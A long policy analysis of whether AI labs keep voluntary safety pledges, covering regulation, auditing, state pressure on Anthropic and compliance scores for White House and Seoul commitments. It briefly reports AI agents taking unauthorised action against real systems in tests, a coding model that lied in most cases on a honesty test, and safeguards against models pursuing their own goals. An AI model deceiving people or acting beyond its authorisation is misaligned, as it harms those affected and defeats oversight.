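In the example, both labs suffer when both skip safety work. In reality, much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with either company, such as the victims of an epidemic that someone engineered with an AI model. Askell and colleagues cite a Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers can choose another make, but pedestrians have no say in which cars are on the road. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because other people suffer it.

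This argument would hold even without competition, since a company with no rivals would still have too little reason to protect outsiders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the hazard that a racing lab imposes on others from the effect of the contest itself, and both from impatience. The distinction matters because labs could agree to stop racing and still settle on a level of risk that suited them but endangered the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits, so they would have no such reason to avoid a disaster that killed many people but left both firms in business.

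For harm that nobody can reverse or compensate, Thomas argues, a lawsuit comes too late and the rules have to apply before release.

### Judging one's own compliance

A company that tests its own model has usually spent heavily on it and has customers waiting, so even honest testers may give the model the benefit of the doubt. Hiring an outside auditor may not help, because letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. The paper recommends that auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess and that they observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and working for those companies. Both conditions may be hard to meet, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

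In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe.

An independent evaluator is also of limited use if it can only give an opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that eight days after OpenAI proposed testers without the power to block a release, Anthropic published a proposal that would give the government that power. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could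 speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release on those grounds only, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

American legislators have mostly not required outside evaluation. CSIS reports that New York removed such a requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California added one to SB 53 and then removed it. Illinois kept one in a law approved in 2026.

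### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

In other dangerous industries, companies need outside approval to proceed. In aviation, as The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* explains, a manufacturer's confidence in a new aircraft is not enough to put it into service. The FAA must certify it first.

Amodei estimates that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, partly because the agencies assume that drugs often do not work and often have serious safety problems. He wants to speed up this process for medicines while introducing government approval for AI models. These positions are compatible if AI models are becoming more dangerous and medicines more predictable, but drug approval shows how long the process can take.

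Thomas describes close monitoring of nuclear power by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, alongside private insurers and a self-regulatory body that the industry created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The regulator and the insurers were already in place and did not prevent the accident, so a licence does not guarantee safety.

Cars are regulated more loosely. American manufacturers generally certify their own vehicles, while a federal agency investigates defects and can compel recalls. This suits a product whose faults appear one crash at a time, but it would work much less well for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe on first use.

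AI is harder to certify than an aircraft or a reactor, whose design is fairly stable. The same AI model can behave differently in different products, and test results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. The AI Monitor concludes that AI regulation should borrow aviation's principle of shared authority but not its detailed rules and procedures.

### Outlasting the people who made the promise

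A company's safety framework depends on its current leaders. A new chief executive, or the same one under pressure from investors, can revise it through the company's own procedure, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A legal duty is harder to escape because the company has to persuade legislators to repeal it, and opponents can publicly argue against repeal. The duty also helps employees who favor caution, since they no longer have to win the same argument whenever a rival launches a product.

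A law can make a safety duty permanent, but the benefit depends on what the duty requires. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the laws that passed largely match what the industry was already doing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down dangerous models, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that duty. The laws that passed may stop companies from weakening their current practices, but they require little more.

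### Objections and replies

Opponents doubt that regulators know enough to oversee AI. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour a regulator, concede that the science of testing is unsettled and that the experts increasingly work for private companies. They suggest certifying a company's procedures and monitoring them continuously, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They also want the regulator to admit that its early findings are provisional. Thomas would have the industry write the rules itself, through a body that companies must join. A government agency would oversee this body and could change or reject its rules. Company fees would let the body pay market wages. FINRA already works this way, with a budget of $1.3 billion.

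Rules also age quickly. Lawyers call this the pacing problem, which Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes as the inability of legal systems to adapt as fast as technology changes. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought detailed legislation would probably miss the real risks, and he supported disclosure laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to write rules for. The details can be updated without new legislation, as the EU's code of practice shows. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and its supervising agency has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months, which is much faster than legislation but still a long time in AI.

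Large companies may turn the rules to their own advantage. When Amodei argued in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that any established company asking for regulation deserves scepticism. Axios notes that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the leading labs. Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs would keep few rivals out. His argument is convincing about new entrants, but companies can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules. Thomas accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to overrule it.

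Finally, companies might move to places with weaker rules. Bores replies that New York imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial firms in 2017 and on other businesses in 2019, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. That is encouraging, but banks have many other reasons to stay in New York. Companies have less reason to leave if a law applies to everyone selling in a market, because they could escape it only by giving up their customers there.

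Binding rules are harder to apply to foreign rivals that never sell in the regulating country. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The invented example shows why this worries people. If the fine applies only to Lab A, then Lab A keeps the safeguard and Lab B skips it, which leaves Lab A at −7, worse than the −4 it would get with no law.

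How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Hassabis's proposed review would take up to thirty days before each release, and a leading lab could probably survive that delay. A leading lab required to stop development could lose its lead. For a requirement like that, the employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort.

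## The claim that safeguards hold when little is at stake and fail under state pressure

The cases for pledges and for regulation both give the government a helpful role. It threatens companies with a law if they break their promises, or it enforces the law once there is one. A more pessimistic argument starts from governments that want a safeguard removed. It has four premises:

1. A safeguard lasts only while breaking it would cost more than it would gain for whoever is able to break it.
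2. That gain grows with the commercial and military value of the model.
3. The state is the last enforcer of both contracts and laws.
4. When the state itself wants the safeguard gone, nobody is left to enforce it.

The conclusion is that pledges, safety institutes and laws are weakest for the models that could do the most harm, but the premises are about how valuable a model is. The conclusion follows only if the most valuable models are also the most dangerous and the safeguard restricts what makes them valuable. The argument gives no reason to expect failure from a safeguard that barely reduces a model's value, such as Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

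### Who makes the argument

Several writers have each made part of this argument about AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the usual definition of a commitment: an actor is committed when breaking its word would be impossible or costly, and the commitment is credible when others believe it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI companies cannot credibly promise safety without outside enforcement, and cites the end of Biden's AI order as an example of such enforcement disappearing. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the pressure to weaken promises grows with the money involved.

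In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma that the government maintains by rewarding whichever company drops its limits. If so, giving regulators more power may only give an authoritarian government another means of coercion. *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, by the campaign group PauseAI, starts from the same events and concludes that binding regulation is the answer, because companies will not withstand both competition and government coercion. The officials doing the coercing might also enforce that regulation, so the conclusion makes more sense if a legislature can bind them too.

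### Kings who did not repay their loans

The problem is much older than AI. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast asked how a ruler can persuade anyone to lend to him when nobody can force him to repay. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

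A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. But North and Weingast argue that this reason weakens when a war threatens his survival, because he then cares much less about future loans than about the money he can keep now. They also describe rulers who seized the wealth of one source of money when another became available, as Edward I did when he confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating there on a larger scale.

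A government that can replace its AI supplier is in a similar position. Rozenshtein predicted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (20 February 2026) that if Anthropic kept its limits on military use, the government would get AI without them from someone else. A week later, the government punished Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon, although that deal had limits of its own.

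North and Weingast also describe a remedy. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament gave him enough revenue to reduce the temptation to default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the state. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises the critics' argument that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. The critics dispute how much the revolution achieved, but not the explanation of the earlier defaults.

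The history supports the idea that rulers under pressure break promises, but it also suggests that a divided state can bind itself. The king's creditors could help to veto a default because they belonged to a class that Parliament represented. But the people an AI safeguard protects, such as those a government might put under surveillance, are not party to the contract and may have nobody to veto a change on their behalf.

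### Adding the state to the two-lab example

In the invented example of two labs, the safeguard held as long as the expected fine pF (the chance of being caught times the fine) was greater than the 3 that a lab gained by skipping it. Now suppose the government gives a lab a reward worth B for dropping the safeguard. The lab keeps it only if

pF > 3 + B.

With p at 0.1 and F at 40, the expected fine is 4. The table shows what happens as the government's behaviour changes.

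| Situation | Expected fine | Gain from dropping the safeguard | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Reward of 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| No reward, but p falls to 0.05 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Reward of 2, and a second enforcer with the same p and F | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| No fine, but the government makes dropping it cost 4 | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The safeguard fails if the reward for dropping it is above 1, and a punishment for keeping it has the same effect. The government can also get the safeguard dropped without paying or threatening anyone, by letting p fall below 0.075. This is easier to do quietly, because an agency can open fewer investigations without announcing a change of policy.

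State rewards also weaken the informal arrangement in which each lab keeps the safeguard only as long as the other does. With no fine, a single reward of 2 raises the minimum weight a lab must give the next round's payoff for the arrangement to hold from 60% to about 71%. If the government pays 2 in every round, the arrangement collapses however patient the labs are. Each lab then gets −4 + 2 = −2 when both drop the safeguard, the same as when both kept it, so the threat of retaliation deters neither.

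Governments often need only one supplier. Suppose two labs compete for a single contract worth 1.5, which goes to the lab that drops the safeguard, or to either with equal chance if both do. If its rival keeps the safeguard, a lab gains 4.5 by dropping it, which is more than the expected fine of 4. If the rival has already dropped it, the lab gains only 3.75 by doing the same, so it does better to keep the safeguard. One lab therefore drops the safeguard while the other keeps its word, and the government gets the unrestricted model it wanted.

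### Pledges that cost nothing to keep

The premise that a safeguard lasts only while breaking it would bring no net gain can easily become true by definition. If a company keeps an expensive safeguard, someone can always say that it must have valued its reputation or its conscience more than the money. Testing the premise requires estimating what the company would gain and lose by breaking the safeguard before seeing what it does.

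One also has to set aside pledges that companies lose nothing by keeping. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reports Anthropic's statement that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. Until then, Anthropic had lost little military business by ruling out those two uses, so its record of keeping the limits is very weak evidence of how strong they were.

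Anthropic kept its limits even when they became expensive after Hegseth's order. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits it with the most forceful resistance any major AI company has shown to any government. A defender of the premise can reply that the refusal also brought benefits that partly offset the expense, since Tillipman reports that a boycott by users angry at OpenAI helped make Anthropic's Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, and if any unexpected benefit can explain a refusal afterwards, no refusal could count against the premise.

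Successful resistance can also make the next confrontation harder. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, after thousands of employees had signed a petition and a dozen had resigned. According to the National Law Review, the Pentagon concluded that it could not base its AI strategy on cooperation that a supplier might withdraw under pressure from its own staff, which prepared the way for a more coercive approach.

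### What a valuable model does to the incentives

The direct reward for selling to the military can be small. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion from investors, according to *Anthropic defies Pentagon on AI guardrails, faces US government blacklist* (2026), so the contract was worth less than 1% of that.

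The threatened punishment was much larger. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) says Hegseth appeared to threaten to bar all Pentagon suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Because those suppliers include the companies that provide Anthropic's cloud storage and chips, Chatham House called this a "death sentence" for any company in that position. The premise about gains should therefore cover what a government can take away as well as what it can pay. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's contract terms can also become rules for products outside the military, because the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer.

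In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued that talk of an arms race with China was leading people to accept more risk from military AI than from earlier technologies. Hegseth's memo, issued nine months later, fits their warning closely, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

But Khlaaf and Myers West's own history includes a counterexample. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed the first formal methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. He recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. The rivalry did not stop Americans from setting strict standards. An army also has its own reasons to reject equipment that fails. Military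 value clearly increases a government's interest in removing limits on how it may use a model, but it is much less clear that military value reduces its interest in testing whether the model works reliably.

### Whether the state always has the last word

The claim is mostly right about contracts. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, explains that the US government can end a contract or order changes to it on its own authority. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier that objects usually must keep working and claim money later. The flexible agreements the Pentagon often uses for AI prototypes may lack even those protections. OpenAI's contract ties its limits to existing laws and policies, which the government gets to interpret first. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes procurement rules in development that would require suppliers to grant the government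 irrevocable rights to any lawful use.

The best exception is a technical safeguard that a company can enforce without going to court. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company's models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates itself. But OpenAI can keep those filters only while its customer tolerates them, so it still needs bargaining power. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling employees he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicting that at least one rival would do whatever the government wanted. In his memo, Hegseth told the department to use models without such constraints.

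### Who can oppose the executive

The state is made up of separate bodies, so one may still be able to enforce a safeguard when another opposes it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, in a parallel case, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

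Even the favourable ruling came six months after the punishment began. A court can stop a government from punishing a company that refuses to sell it an unrestricted model, but the government can still avoid the safeguard by buying such a model elsewhere.

American states can fill some of the gaps the federal government leaves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats SB 53 as a partial replacement for the federal safety requirements that Trump revoked. In the two-lab example, a state attorney general can keep a safeguard in place by enforcing state law after the federal government has lost interest, unless federal law pre-empts the state's.

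Foreign governments offer limited help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveyed jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% of their relevant provisions are in binding law. None of those outside the European Union requires developers to evaluate their models. Whether EU rules help people elsewhere depends on how companies comply. A company may be able to give its European customers extra documentation and sell the same model in other countries without it. But if complying means changing the model itself, the company may keep the safeguard everywhere to avoid the cost of making a separate version for each market. EU rules could therefore preserve a safeguard that the US government disliked, but they would not determine what the American military may do with an American model.

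Rozenshtein puts his hopes in Congress, which could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must build into them. Such limits would survive a change of supplier or president. This is close to North and Weingast's remedy of making the executive ask a legislature before it changes the terms. But such a law would be hard to pass. According to Just Security, a legal and policy publication, the administration's national framework for AI aims to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development while pre-empting the states.

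The claim is too strong because usually only part of the state wants to remove a safeguard, and other parts can resist. But a defence secretary can blacklist a company in a day, while a court may take half a year to respond and a legislature much longer.

### Explanations that do not need state pressure

On 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline for accepting its terms, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The two events appear to be unrelated, although Gregory mentions them together. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the policy revision did not change. *Anthropic defies Pentagon on AI guardrails* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the revision had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. The AI Monitor accepts Anthropic's own explanation that it made the change because of competition.

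Anthropic kept two limits that the government had attacked, and in the same week gave up a promise that the government had left alone. If state pressure were the main threat to safeguards, one would expect the opposite. This is one company in one week, and Anthropic may have cared more about the two limits, but the case is a good reason not to blame the state every time a company drops a safeguard.

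Governments can also weaken safeguards for commercial reasons. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules 18 months later, in late 2023, well before Trump's re-election. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of compliance could kill it. France wanted a national champion, which is enough to explain its reversal without military demands or American threats.

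Gregory might answer that governments shape the competition, so the two causes are hard to separate, but they call for different remedies. If companies weaken safeguards because their rivals do, a rule that binds them all should help. If they do so because the executive branch wants them to, the same rule will work only if someone independent of that branch enforces it.

Elections may also explain why safeguards fail. Trump would presumably have revoked Biden's AI order even if the models had been worth much less. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as Kraus reports. It continued to test for more dangerous behaviour, and in July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. The institute dropped work on lesser harms and kept work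 on graver ones, contrary to the pessimistic argument.

### When the government wants more safety

State pressure can also add safeguards, as the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models did. In the last row of the table, a lab keeps the safeguard even without a fine, because dropping it would anger the government. Officials in the same administration can push for both more and fewer safeguards. The June order on voluntary testing replaced a more ambitious draft that Trump had withdrawn, and the Hoover Institution notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

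These events better fit the more modest claim that safeguards tend to follow what the executive wants, which is sometimes more safeguards. This is still worrying, because the executive may want the wrong ones. Lawfare suggests that getting a model through the government's review may depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. It also warns that if civilian agencies lack the capacity to respond to a crisis, heavy-handed restrictions may be the only alternative. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, proposes that Congress create a body to review models, along with a narrow emergency power that requires written reasons, strict time limits and review by judges.

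Anyone who calls a government's removal of a safeguard a failure also needs to show that the safeguard was preventing harm. Some company limits may be unwise, and elected governments are supposed to decide how the military uses its tools. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic were extreme, but points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force a fighter and then choose its missions.

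### What would count for and against the claim

The best tests of this claim are cases in which a government openly demands that a company drop a safeguard and the company would lose a lot by refusing. They are especially useful when the government and the market push in different directions, because the effects of state pressure are then easier to distinguish from those of competition.

| Where to look | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
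|---|---|---|
| Timing of changes | Companies drop safeguards soon after officials object to them, and keep others that cost just as much | Companies drop safeguards after rivals pull ahead, whether or not officials objected |
| Government suppliers | Companies that depend on government contracts loosen more than similar companies that do not | Both groups loosen to the same extent |
| Refusals | One company refuses and the government gets the same use of AI from another | Several companies refuse, or Congress prohibits the use |
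| Court rulings | Companies give way before a court rules, or after winning | Courts act in time, and other companies then adopt similar limits |
| Enforcement of laws | Investigations decline as models become more valuable, while the text of the law stays the same | A regulator or state attorney general stops or fines a valuable model against the executive's wishes |
| Safety institutes | Governments cut tests for the gravest dangers first | Governments cut other work and protect those tests |

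## Do companies keep pledges that nobody enforces?

Most of the time, governments neither force AI companies to keep their safety pledges nor press them to drop those pledges. The best evidence of what companies do in that situation is their record on the promises they made to the White House starting in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### What the companies promised

The White House's three-page list contained eight commitments. Seven companies accepted it in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. That September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the list could also apply to companies well behind the leaders.

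Almost nothing on that list would stop a company from releasing a product. The Seoul commitments went further. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the companies would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Under the text, though, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and they could withhold commercially sensitive details if the harm to their business outweighed the benefit to society.

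### Scoring the White House promises

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published the first full study of whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They used the original wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on each. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children", so the companies probably did not know exactly what they had promised either.

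The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
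|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety teams and safety research, protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
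| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, train workers, inform citizens | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Guard the files that make up a trained model against theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Either is the worst of the eight results. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but the tables give it full marks. The higher figure, with ten zeros, probably reflects the final scoring, because the overall average of 53.3% is correct only if Palantir's points are included.

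The best result, for watermarking, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got the marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

One explanation for these scores is that companies keep a promise when it requires little sacrifice. Some of the results fit this well. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which is also how they sell them. All 16 also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium set up under the American safety institute. Joining is easy, but only OpenAI and Anthropic went on to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Securing model weights also takes sacrifice, because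 it is expensive and can slow down a company's own researchers.

Bug bounties are evidence against this explanation. Paying outsiders to report flaws costs little for companies of this size, yet the average score for third-party reporting was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Salesforce had a bounty programme but had not stated that it covered AI systems. Adding that to its website might have earned it a point. The companies also promised to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI, which would cost even less, but the researchers found no company that had done so. Most of the companies concerned did adopt watermarking, which takes real engineering and some cooperation with rivals.

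Bounties may burden companies more than they appear to, since every flaw an outsider finds can embarrass the company. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that company policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action. But the explanation then fits only because we added this drawback after seeing the score.

It may matter more whether an organisation turns companies' vague promises into a shared routine. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models sit on the steering committee of the same standards body for labelling content. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments, and its members scored highest. However, those members also include the richest AI developers, which have the most staff to write and publish policies, so the forum's own effect is hard to isolate.

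### What a low score means

The study measures only what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have been doing the work privately. This limitation matters most for security, where a company has good reason to keep some details secret. Even so, for each security measure on the list, at least one company had published something.

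Some of the zero scores hardly count as broken promises, because the White House gave nearly the same list of commitments to every company, including several that mostly do not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

The scoring could also be too generous, since the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

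A high score also does not prove that the pledge changed anything, because the researchers had no earlier scores to compare with and no group of similar companies that had declined to sign. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the list.

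The history of one company's own safety framework is better evidence of a pledge changing behaviour. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop more accurate filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, because the policy required them before the company could release more capable models. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is describing its own success, but the claim is specific, and the work involved many parts of the company. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

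### Publishing a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect. The companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and anyone can see whether each one did.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published the frameworks they promised, according to a comparison of the signatory list with the frameworks METR found. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had not. More than a third of the signatories therefore broke a promise to write and publish a document, and the cost of writing one cannot explain why.

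The published frameworks also vary in how much of the Seoul text they include. The signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. Nine of the ten frameworks set conditions for holding back a release, but only six set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI included only the release conditions, and Cohere included neither. Halting development is usually more expensive, since a company that withholds one model can keep working on the next, so the cost of compliance does seem to affect which promises companies include.

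### Late, missing and disputed safety reports

Even a published framework may be unclear about when the company has to act. Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, Gallagher describes several disputes over whether companies followed their own frameworks.

The clearest case is xAI, which issued a draft framework made up mostly of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. In the August version, xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, more dangerous when the model can act on a user's behalf. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just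 under the limit.

Google's framework promises new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode without publishing a new safety report. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new evaluations, Google first said that those for the older model applied, then later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that users had been running that model since the update. If Google did run the tests in time, it kept its promise to evaluate the model but left the public unable to check.

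OpenAI and two outside critics disagree about what the company's safety framework required when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. On one reading of the framework, that classification also required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The critics found the text unambiguous. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before release. California has since alleged in court that OpenAI broke its own policies in other ways.

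The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot be used to estimate how often companies comply. But like the Cruise lawsuit, they show that precise promises are easier to test. Outsiders could catch xAI because it had published a number.

### The grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent out a survey, which five of the companies completed. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

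| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved slightly, but the panel and the indicators had changed, so the small gains may mean little. The report's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. A company can raise its average grade by publishing more documents while dropping its most demanding pledge.

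The grades are also a poor measure of promise-keeping because they reflect the reviewers' own idea of good practice, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. The review does help show whether Mistral and Z.ai kept a promise, because both had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. More than a year after the deadline, the institute noted that Z.ai still had none, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

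Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers add their own controls. The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' official statements as true, which could make the grades too high.

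The reviewers' lowest marks were for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in the table of results, although the highest grade in the written summary is C−. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The published policies don't go that far, but Anthropic's now allows for the possibility of going ahead with a model it considers dangerous.

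### How Anthropic's commitment to pause ended

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, required the company to pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability before a stricter set of safeguards was ready. The policy described the first sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Anthropic hoped that by the time models were dangerous enough to need the later sets, governments would see the problem and help.

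Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct readers who thought the pause was binding.

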